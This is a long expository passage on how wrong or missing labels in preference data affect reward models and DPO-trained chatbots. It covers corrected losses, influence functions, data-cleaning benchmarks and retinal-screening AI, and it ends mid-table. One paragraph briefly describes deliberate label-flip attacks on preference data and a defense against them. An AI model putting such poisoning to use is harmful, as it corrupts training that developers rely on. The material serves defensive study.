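Many developers now skip the reward model and train the chatbot on preference pairs directly, with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but scores a response by how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it since training began. Training on a wrong label therefore pushes the chatbot itself toward the worse response.

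Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a corrected loss called rDPO. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, the loss for each pair is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The average of this loss over random label flips equals the loss that the correct labels would have produced. An older alternative, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other, which discourages very large gaps. The table compares how strongly they push on a gap of 4 when 5% of the labels are wrong. A positive number means the loss widens the gap, and a negative number means it narrows the gap.

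| Loss | Right label | Wrong label | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.018 | −0.982 | −0.032 |
| Allowance for random answers | 0.017 | −0.240 | 0.004 |
| cDPO | −0.032 | −0.932 | −0.077 |
| rDPO | 0.074 | −1.038 | 0.018 |

With no wrong labels, the ordinary loss would have an average pull of 0.018, and only rDPO restores that average when some labels are wrong. It makes right and wrong labels pull harder by the same small amount, and because there are far more right labels, the average comes out correct. The correction therefore works across a large collection of similar pairs but doesn't protect against any particular wrong label.

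Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 preference pairs and flipped 40% of the labels at random. A separate program scored how positive the reviews were, up to a maximum of 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. Applying the same correction to a reward model used to train the language model raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

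These were ideal conditions for the method. The researchers had removed pairs that were close in quality, flipped every remaining label with the same probability, and knew what that probability was. In practice, a team has to estimate the rate, for example by trying several values and testing the results. According to the paper's theory, the correction also needs more pairs by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of wrong labels. That factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

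The weakest part is the assumption that every pair has the same error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate error rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the gap between their scores. They put this estimate into the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used. A pair with an estimated error rate of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the effect reverses, as if someone had flipped the label.

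This is more realistic but harder to check. If 70% of people choose A over B, it may be that everyone prefers A and 30% recorded their choice wrongly, or that nobody made a mistake and 30% prefer B. One label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the result depends on what the method assumes about the causes of errors.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) analyses another family of losses, in which the penalties for the two possible labels add up to a constant. A simple example is a penalty of one minus the probability the model gives the recorded winner. With these losses, random flips at a fixed rate below 50% shrink the loss without moving its lowest point. In the example, right and wrong labels both pull with a strength of 0.018 at a gap of 4, so a wrong label offsets exactly one right label. However, a right label also has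 almost no pull on a pair that the model has badly misjudged, so the model corrects such mistakes slowly.

Someone might also flip labels deliberately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that predicts, before training, how much harm a flip could do. Under the ordinary loss, flipping a label always changes its pull on the gap by 1. At a gap of 4, the pull goes from 0.018 in one direction to 0.982 in the other, and at a gap of 0, it stays at 0.5 but reverses direction. How much this moves the model depends on how different the two responses are to the model. The method removes a chosen number of pairs with the largest difference, or gives them less weight. That makes sense against an attacker who picks the most damaging labels, but it would probably waste good data if the wrong labels were honest mistakes, since pairs with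 a strong contrast may teach the model the most.

### Random errors shrink differences

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data. Based on a curve fitted to the results, the average score gap between the recorded winner and loser halved with about 16% of the labels flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

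The usual accuracy test showed little of the effect of flipped labels. With 10% of the labels flipped, the small model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it preferred a different response in 11% of them, although retraining on identical labels would also have changed some preferences. With half the labels flipped, the model no longer distinguished between better and worse responses, but it did not learn the opposite preferences. Its confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test pairs to almost none, while confident wrong ones did not become more common.

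Shrinking every gap between rewards by the same proportion would keep the responses in the same order, but it could still affect the chatbot. Reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling that penalty. In practice the gaps shrink unevenly, and some responses change places. Wu tested this by having each small reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scoring the choices with the model trained on the original labels. As the share of flipped labels rose, the benefit of choosing fell, and at 50% the choices were no better than random. Even then, the faulty model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a team that watched only those scores would have thought the choices were improving.

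Other experiments also found gradual damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of the training labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. Some random labels are correct by chance, so these noise levels are not directly comparable with Wu's. But Xu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a 10% increase in flipped preferences could cut a chatbot's win rate by 30%.

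The effect of wrong labels also depends partly on the type of reward model. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers that take one response at a time and predict whether it won. The labels came from simulated raters who made mistakes in 5% to 38% of comparisons, more often when the responses were close in quality. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. Raters in real projects often disagree far more than 10% of the time, although much of that disagreement is due to taste rather than error.

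### Systematic errors become part of the model

Random errors go in both directions, so with enough data the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones. Systematic errors do not cancel out. Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model will learn a score gap of ln(3), or about 1.1, in favour of the longer response. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same people would make the estimate of that gap more precise but would not remove it.

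Small biases also affect the trained model. In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, conditions that raters share move their preference for one response from 50% to 53%, which shifts the fitted reward gap by 0.12. The shift is slight for one pair, but if raters consistently favour a certain kind of wording, the model can learn to reward that wording wherever it appears. Training a chatbot on those rewards then encourages it to use the wording as often as possible. Reinforcement learning amplifies such errors instead of averaging them out, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

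A systematic error distorts the model only if it is tied to some feature of the responses. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted the ratings along the scale in the same way for every item, accuracy hardly changed. A preference for length is more harmful because the model can recognise length in new responses.

Random errors can make existing biases relatively stronger. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped without regard to length. A likely explanation is that the flips weakened what the model learned about quality more than what it learned about length, which is easier to detect.

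### Hard items can spoil easy ones

Hard items also produce unreliable labels, and training on them can make a model misjudge items that nobody disputes. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) named this effect hard-case bias in *Learning with Annotation Noise* and defined it as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data.

One theory of rater disagreement assumes that everyone agrees on easy items and that each rater decides a hard one by tossing a coin, which may be weighted by personal bias. Some hard items will look easy because all the coins land the same way. With two raters and fair coins, this happens half the time, so a second rater exposes only about half of the hard items.

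How much hard-case bias matters depends on the loss. If training minimises the number of mistakes, the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. In the worst case, a model trained on 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, would make errors on about 1% of easy items. But finding the model with the fewest mistakes takes far too long on large datasets, so developers use other losses.

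The paper analyses the voted perceptron, a popular method at the time. The method draws a boundary between two classes and moves it after every mistake, by an amount that grows with the item's distance from the boundary. If the hard items lie far from the boundary, their random labels keep moving it across the easy items nearby, and the model's error rate on easy items may never fall, however much data the team collects. The proof shows only that this can happen, because it uses a simplified version of the method and places the hard items where they do the most damage.

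Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, looked for the effect in real ratings. They recruited 22 students to read ten texts and judge, for the first appearance of each word, whether it was related in meaning to an earlier word. A related word counted as "old" and any other as "new". The researchers dropped two students as outliers and kept 20, whose kappa was a moderate 0.45. They then sorted the words by the number of students who had called them old:

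- easy, if at most 2 or at least 17 of the 20 did so (54% of words);
- hard, if 3 to 8 or 12 to 16 did (38%);
- very hard, if 9 to 11 did (8%).

The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate old words from new ones, using two measures of how closely a word was related to earlier ones. One measure was based on the words that appear near each word in newspaper articles, and the other on WordNet, an electronic dictionary. For each of five mixes of items, they trained the classifier on 80% of the relevant items and tested it on the remaining easy and hard ones. They repeated the experiment 25 times with different random splits. Easy and hard words received the majority label, and very hard words received a label chosen by coin toss.

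| Training items | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.781 | 0.643 |
| Easy and hard | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 0.761 | 0.650 |
| Hard | 0.620 | 0.626 |
| Easy and a weighted sample of 100 hard | 0.779 | 0.645 |

Adding the hard items lowered accuracy on easy items by 1.7 percentage points and raised it on hard items by 1.1. Both changes were statistically significant, but the 25 splits reused the same words, so the test overstates the certainty of these results. Adding the coin-toss labels made no significant further difference. The classifier trained only on hard items called every word "new" in 24 of the 25 runs, so its scores of 0.620 and 0.626 are roughly what always answering "new" would achieve. Compared with that baseline, none of the mixes taught the classifier much about hard items.

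The researchers also found out why the classifier did worse on easy items. In one text that mentioned an observation deck, WordNet linked "deck" to the earlier word "buy", because "deck" can mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. Most students sensibly called the word new. Training on hard items like this one made the classifier rely less on WordNet, so it missed easy cases in which WordNet was right, such as the link between "wife" and "partner". It found 42% of the easy words that were old, down from 53%, although it was right more often when it called a word old.

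The labels on the hard items were therefore of some use, and the hard items were not in the worst possible places. The damage occurred because the classifier had only two measures and could not distinguish a misleading dictionary link from a good one. A modern language model uses the whole sentence and would probably handle the deck correctly, so the 1.7-point figure does not carry over to preference data. The general mechanism might still apply wherever a model cannot detect what made an item hard.

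### Pairs that are too difficult for the model

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in DPO. They trained models on half of a dataset and calculated the penalty on each pair in the other half, repeating this until every pair had three measurements. They counted a pair as difficult if its average penalty was high. This measures difficulty for the model, and raters may find the same pair easy.

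The researchers then trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, including the difficult pairs lowered the overall win rate by 9.4%. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing easy pairs in among the difficult ones prevented the decline. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. In a test with a smaller dataset, a 3-billion-parameter model performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model performed best with the easiest 81%.

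Gao and colleagues conclude that these pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabeled, partly because flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help. But that test cannot rule out many errors, because if 40% of those labels had been wrong, flipping them all would have left 60% wrong. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, and that the corrected ratings picked a different winner in nearly half of the examples. The win rates also came from an AI judge, and the training favoured longer answers. Even so, the benefit for larger models is hard to explain by wrong labels alone.

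Label errors seem to play a bigger part in HH-RLHF. The ten reward models trained by Wang, Zheng and colleagues disagreed on average with about 25% of its labels, even though they had been trained on them. The researchers ranked the pairs by how far the models scored the recorded winner above the loser, then trained a new model on each tenth of the ranking. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance, which suggests that most of the labels in each were wrong. The models trained on the next two tenths performed close to chance, as expected for pairs with little difference between the responses.

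Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why models learn so little from close pairs in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. If 60% of people would prefer A, a single vote records either A or B as the winner, and ordinary training treats the result as certain. Estimating that 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 93 ratings. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. It agreed with the dataset's labels less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest.

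It is less clear whether errors on close pairs do more harm than errors on clear ones. Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs left the small model almost unable to separate good responses from bad and changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for flipping the clear pairs. This is surprising because a mistake about a close pair should matter least. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) suggests the opposite. Its method, which also uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, performed worse when the flips were spread evenly over the data but held up when they fell mostly on close pairs. The two experiments used different training methods and chose the flips differently, so neither settles the question.

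### Tracing a model's errors to single preferences

When a reward model has a fault, a team can look for the training pairs that caused it. Removing each pair in turn and retraining would take far too long, but a technique called influence functions estimates the result. It works in three steps:

1. Collect a small validation set of pairs with trusted labels that would reveal the fault.
2. For each training pair, estimate how the model would change if that pair counted slightly more.
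3. Calculate whether this change would raise or lower the penalty on the validation set. Pairs that would raise it most are the chief suspects.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, then used a validation set in which the better response was concise. A flipped pair received a more suspicious score than an unflipped one 80% of the time. In a second test, they flipped 4.2% of the labels to favour flattery or agreement with the user, and the flipped pair received the more suspicious score 71% of the time. Other ways of spotting outliers, such as measuring how unusual a pair was or how unsure the model was about it, reached about 60%.

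The researchers then searched the original data, without any planted errors. People checked the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 chosen at random:

| Verdict | Most suspicious | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 47 | 13 |
| Right label | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The search found wrong labels more than three times as often as a random check would. But 38 of the labels it flagged were right, so the search is better for choosing which pairs to check than for deleting pairs automatically.

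The method is also fairly practical. Min and colleagues compressed the record of each pair's effect from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so they could process 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough to find the planted errors, but those pairs had to resemble the training data. The success rate fell to 62% with a validation set from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also reports promising results, but tested only one small dataset because the calculations are computationally demanding.

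What counts as an error depends on the validation set. If the set favours concise answers, the choices of people who honestly prefer detail will look harmful, and vice versa. Before removing such pairs, a team has to decide whether the preference is a fault in the ratings or something the chatbot should learn.

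## When to leave items out, and what is lost

Deleting a doubtful item is the quickest way to deal with it, and takes far less work than repairing it or finding a specialist to rate it. Deletion also keeps a wrong label from distorting training. But the model can't learn anything useful from a deleted item either. If the deleted items differ from the rest, the remaining data misrepresent what people ask chatbots and how well chatbots answer.

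### The case for removing doubtful pairs

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) gives the best evidence for deletion. It introduces PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. People labeled HH-RLHF (160,800 training pairs) and HelpSteer2 (8,677), GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback (54,825), and people and AI together labeled PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), which consists of responses to harmful prompts.

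The methods choose suspect pairs in five ways:

- Six public reward models vote on each pair, and a model disputes the label if it scores the recorded loser higher. One version acts when at least four models dispute the label, and another only when all six do.
- GPT-4o scores both responses and disputes the label if the recorded loser scores higher.
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset itself measure how far the recorded winner scores above the loser, and the pairs with the lowest gaps are suspect.
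- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it to predict each response. A prompt that gives no help suggests a poor match between prompt and response.
- A tagging model describes each prompt, and the method keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags or the most varied ones. It ignores the labels.

After cleaning each dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on the preferred responses, then on the preference pairs with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

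| How the method chose pairs | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| At least four of six reward models | Remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| At least four of six reward models | Flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| All six reward models | Remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
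| All six reward models | Flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o | Flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Lowest reward gaps | Remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Lowest reward gaps | Flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Prompt's help with the preferred response | Remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Prompt's help, compared between responses | Remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
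| Prompt's help, compared between responses | Flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |
| Most tags | Keep 6,000 prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Most varied tags | Keep 6,000 prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |

Scores on every dataset were highest after removing the pairs where at least four of the six reward models disagreed with the label. The gains were large on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF and small on the other two.

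However, cleaning the data lowered the model's score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. On UltraFeedback, only three of the 13 methods helped.

Yeh and Li also tested the winning cleaning method with seven other training methods, and it raised the score in 26 of 28 comparisons. In one of the two exceptions, the score on HelpSteer2 fell sharply, from 6.920 to 4.305. The seven included rDPO, whose loss already corrects for flipped labels, and cleaning still raised its score on all four datasets.

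With four other language models, the method raised the score in 11 of 16 comparisons. The other five were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had already removed the most disputed items from HelpSteer2, which may have left less room for improvement.

### Why removal usually beat flipping

Five of the methods for choosing pairs come in both versions, which allows 20 direct comparisons across the four datasets. Removal scored higher in 16 of them.

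Flipping a label can help only when the pair is sound and the label is wrong. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee of reward models had disputed and 50 that it had accepted. The accepted prompts tended to contain a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the disputed prompts were greetings, vague questions, or requests that lacked necessary details, such as one for a list of product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Responses to these were often generic or made up.

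Many of these pairs are probably unratable, like the replies to "Hello" in PRISM. If there is no reason to prefer either response, flipping the label replaces one arbitrary answer with another. Some of the disputed pairs had correct labels, and flipping made them wrong. Removing the disputed pairs avoids both problems but also discards the correct labels.

Yeh and Li also explain why the committee did better than GPT-4o alone. They found that when the two disagreed on a pair, the responses were usually close in quality. When both responses are harmful, GPT-4o has to favour one, and about half the time it agrees with the label, so the pair stays in the data. They argue that the committee's six models tend to split on such a pair, which makes removal more likely.

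That explanation is doubtful. If six models voted at random, at least four would dispute the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge voting at random. The committee may instead be better at recognising wrong labels.

### How far to trust the scores

The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the pairs that at least four of the six models disputed gave a score of 8.478 and flipping them gave 3.179. But removing only the pairs that all six disputed gave 3.273, almost as low as flipping. Removing this smaller set halved the score, even though removing the full set raised it by a third. Yeh and Li do not explain this. Two other reward models also gave the same trained models low scores, so the scoring is probably not at fault. Something may have gone wrong in training, which makes the 3.179 weak evidence against flipping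 in particular. On HH-RLHF, flipping the committee's disputed pairs worked nearly as well as removing them.

Another difficulty is that reward models did both the cleaning and the scoring. The committee removes pairs in which people preferred a response that reward models rate poorly, so training on the rest produces a chatbot whose answers reward models rate more highly. The scoring model was not on the committee, but it could share the committee's biases, for example toward a certain length or format. One of the two additional scoring models belongs to the same series as a committee member.

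To check the scores, Yeh and Li had GPT-4o compare each model trained on cleaned data with the model trained on the original data, using their answers to 200 test prompts. The model trained without the committee's disputed pairs won or tied in 65% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. These percentages overstate its advantage because they include ties, which would put even two equally good models above 50%. Yeh and Li also had people judge 50 of the comparisons on HH-RLHF and report high agreement with GPT-4o.

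Using GPT-4o both to clean the data and to judge the resulting models did not guarantee a good result, however. When GPT-4o removed the suspect pairs and then judged the models trained on the remaining data, using the same instructions, those models won or tied only 49% of the time on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. The circularity probably exaggerates the gains without explaining all of them.

The benchmark also has no control for dataset size. None of its 13 methods removes pairs at random, so we can't tell how much of any gain comes from training on less data. Each model trained on its data once, so a smaller dataset also meant a shorter training run. This could matter, because the methods that kept only 6,000 prompts discarded about 96% of HH-RLHF without using the labels and still scored higher than 8 of the other 11 methods.

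Small differences in the table deserve little weight for a similar reason. For the reward-gap method, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. On HelpSteer2, the scores were 5.657, 6.534, 6.401 and 6.544, respectively. A team cleaning its own data would have to find the right share by trial, and an unlucky choice would have lowered the score by far more than the 0.035 points the best one gained.

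Finally, the scores don't measure how many correct labels the committee threw away. Yeh and Li note that they can't measure this without trusted labels, and that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. For example, if people preferred a plain answer to a polished one because they had noticed an error in the polished one, six reward models might disagree with their label.

### A better average can hide a loss

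Removing a kind of item from the training data can raise a model's average score while making the model worse on that kind of item. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier found this in *An Empirical Study of Instance Hardness*, using nine older types of classifier and dozens of datasets. They removed the training items that they predicted at least half the classifiers would get wrong, but kept such items in the test sets.

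| Test items | Accuracy with all training items | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.5% | 79.9% |
| Clearly typical of their own class | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Somewhat similar to another class | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| Very similar to another class | 16.2% | 12.9% |

Accuracy rose on the easy items, as expected from hard-case bias, and fell on the hardest ones. That fall may not be harmful. Smith and colleagues point out that many of the hardest items probably have wrong labels, and a good classifier should disagree with those labels. But if the labels were right, the removal improved average accuracy while making the classifier worse on a difficult group of items.

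The same could happen with the prompts that the committee disputed. People send chatbots greetings, vague questions and incomplete requests. A good chatbot asks what the user wants or points out what is missing, and a chatbot may learn to do this less well if the team removes all such prompts. Yeh and Li report only averages over whole test sets, so their results don't show whether this happens.

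### Missing at random and missing not at random

Removing an unratable item leaves its rating missing. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used a distinction from Donald Rubin to work out whether missing data distort a result. Ratings are missing at random if, among items that look alike in the recorded data, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. If the chance does depend on that, the ratings are missing not at random. Ratings can be missing at random even when some topics have many more missing ratings than others, as long as the dataset records each item's topic.

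Suppose raters must label 1,000 chatbot responses as harmful or harmless. The raters have no medical training and cannot judge 100 of the 200 medical responses, so the team removes those 100. Doctors later assess the removed responses.

| Topic | Rated | Harmful among the rated | Removed | Harmful among the removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 800 | 40 (5%) | 0 | – |
| Medical | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
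| Total | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The rated data suggest that 10% of the responses are harmful. The true figure is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.

The team can correct part of this error without any doctors, because it knows that 20% of the responses are medical. Weighting the medical responses at 20% gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. That would have been the right answer if the ratings had been missing at random within each topic.

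The last percentage point is missing not at random, since the raters found the more dangerous medical responses harder to judge, perhaps because those contained more technical claims. Nothing in the rated data shows this, and more ratings from the same people would not help.

The team can still set limits on the overall rate of harmful responses, which would be 9% if none of the 100 removed responses were harmful and 19% if all were. Asking doctors to assess a random sample of the removed responses narrows this range quickly. If they checked 20 and found 12 harmful, the overall rate would be between about 13% and 17%, with 95% confidence.

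Reweighting helps a reward model less, because the model also has to score kinds of responses that were absent from its training data. If its medical training data included only responses that untrained people could judge, its scores for more technical ones are extrapolations. Counting the 100 rated medical responses twice adds no information about the unrated ones.

Removing raters can create a similar distortion, as when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the least consistent people and some harm labels flipped.

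### Ungradable photographs of the eye

Eye screening shows more clearly what is lost when items are left out, because doctors can often find out later what an unratable item would have shown. Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can prevent blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina and grade the damage. Graders call a photograph ungradable if it is too dark or blurred, or if a cataract blocks the view.

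Google developed an AI system to grade these photographs. In the 2016 development study, on a set of 9,963 American photographs, it detected 90.3% of the cases that needed a specialist (its sensitivity) and cleared 98.1% of the other cases (its specificity). *Reproduction study using public data* reports that eye doctors had graded the quality of all the images used to train and test the system. The paper also cites an estimate that only 75% of the images in a public collection from the same American source are gradable.

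Old photographs from Thailand's national screening programme gave an early indication of how many images the system might have to reject in practice. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reported that 4,595 of 29,943 images, or 15%, were ungradable, and its accuracy figures covered only the gradable ones. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reported that 21% were ungradable in another Thai sample.

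Google then tried the system in 11 Thai clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed the nurses who used it, and found that the system required better images than busy clinics could produce. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the model had learned from high-quality scans and rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

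After each rejection, the clinic told the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses also spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

During the study, the researchers changed how they handled ungradable images. Eye specialists began to review these images together with the patients' medical records, instead of the clinics automatically referring every such patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The equivalent in a rating project is to send unratable items to better-qualified raters and give them more context.

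### Later results from eye screening

By 2025, the system had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked 4,537 of the photographs, each from a different person. For the two most severe stages of the disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%.

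Both figures apply only to gradable photographs. The system rejected 20.9% of the images as ungradable, while specialists rejected only 13.1%. Google had set the threshold high so that the system graded only better images. Such a threshold can improve the reported accuracy, but fewer people get a result. The sample also left out photographs on which the three specialists could not reach a consensus, so some of the hard items were missing.

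The system rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9% of those of younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest cataracts and pupils that do not open widely enough as possible reasons. Reporting accuracy alone would hide that nearly a third of older patients received no grade.

The screening programme sensibly tried to get gradable photographs from these patients first. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if all three were ungradable. If the system still couldn't grade an eye, they treated "ungradable" as a result and referred the patient to a specialist.

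Grading everything would not have solved the problem. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different AI system, also tested in India, that graded 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders had found 50 of those eyes ungradable, and 21 of the 50 had cataracts. A patient with a cataract may need an eye doctor whatever the state of the retina, and a confident grade can hide that need.

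Training on realistic images may help. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a system developed on hospital photographs that experts took after drops had widened the pupils. Field workers took the test images from house to house, using handheld cameras and no drops. The system identified only 63% of the eyes that needed a specialist, although it may have called some of the others ungradable. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) described a system trained on field workers' images from the start, which had a sensitivity of 94%. The two projects used different systems and tests, so the type of training image may account for only part of the gap.

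### Were the excluded patients sicker?

If people with ungradable photographs had far more eye disease than others, excluding them would make the disease look rarer than it is. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues (2012), in *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, studied 47,090 newly diagnosed people who had attended screening. Of the 43,523 with a gradable result, 19.3% had retinopathy. The other 3,567 had ungradable images and no result from a direct examination of the eye. At their next screening:

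- 2,198 had no retinopathy;
- 356 had retinopathy;
- 1,013 still had ungradable images.

Among those with a result the second time, 13.9% had retinopathy, a lower rate than in the main group. These people were older, but their average blood sugar was lower, which may partly explain the difference.

Looker and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which all the retinopathy found later was already present at the first screening and everyone whose images remained ungradable had it too. They report that the overall rate would rise from 19.3% to 19.9%, but their counts work out to 9,778 out of 47,090, or 20.8%. If none of the 1,013 had the disease, the rate would be 18.6%. Exclusion therefore changed the overall rate by at most about 1.5 percentage points, mainly because the group was small and most of its members later got a result.

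An American study, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, reached a similar conclusion. It followed up 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients who had ungradable images and a full eye examination within a year. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients, although milder disease might have been. The follow-up included only patients who went for the examination, and those who didn't go may have been different.

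Excluding unratable items can leave some groups of people underrepresented. In *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, an analysis of a large British health study, participants with ungradable images were older, lived in more deprived areas, and were more likely to be male and non-White. Every medical condition examined was also more common among them. A model developed only on the gradable images would have fewer examples from these groups and could perform worse for them with little effect on its average accuracy.

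### Advice from rating projects

Researchers who run rating projects have published little about when they exclude items that are impossible to rate. Only two of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed described such items as a source of problems. The interviewers had planned to ask whether participants had ever excluded one, but the paper quotes no answers. Three participants said that items in their projects were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single label each.

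The paper matches each source of bad ratings to possible remedies. For error, it suggests retraining raters, giving them feedback or removing them. For ambiguity and subjectivity, it suggests better instructions or a better set of answer options. When the wrong kind of rater answered, it suggests filtering the raters. It suggests removing items only for impossibility, and even then it also suggests reprocessing the data.

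It is therefore important to confirm that an item is impossible to annotate before deleting it. Harvey and colleagues recommend a "cannot annotate" option, partly because it helps show whether the item is impossible or the instructions are unclear.

Reprocessing items can also change what the ratings measure. One interviewee's team was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and began by rating single sentences. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting one another, so the raters struggled to decide whether an exchange counted once or several times. The team switched to longer passages, expecting agreement to improve. These were easier to rate, but a passage that repeated a stereotype five times now counted once, even though the repetition might have influenced a jury.

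### A rule for deciding what to remove

The evidence supports asking three questions about an unratable item, in this order:

1. Can the team restore what is missing? If so, it should repair the item and collect new ratings.
2. Could someone else rate it? If so, it should go to a person with the right knowledge or language.
3. Will the finished system meet items like this in use? If not, the team can remove the item. If it will, the team should keep the item, with a record that nobody could rate it.

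The last question separates faults in the data collection from situations that arise in real use. The finished chatbot will not face an attachment that the rating software failed to display, but it will normally have to deal with users who forget to attach a file. The two items could look the same to a rater, so the team has to check the original conversation.

| Cause | First remedy | If the remedy fails |
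|---|---|---|
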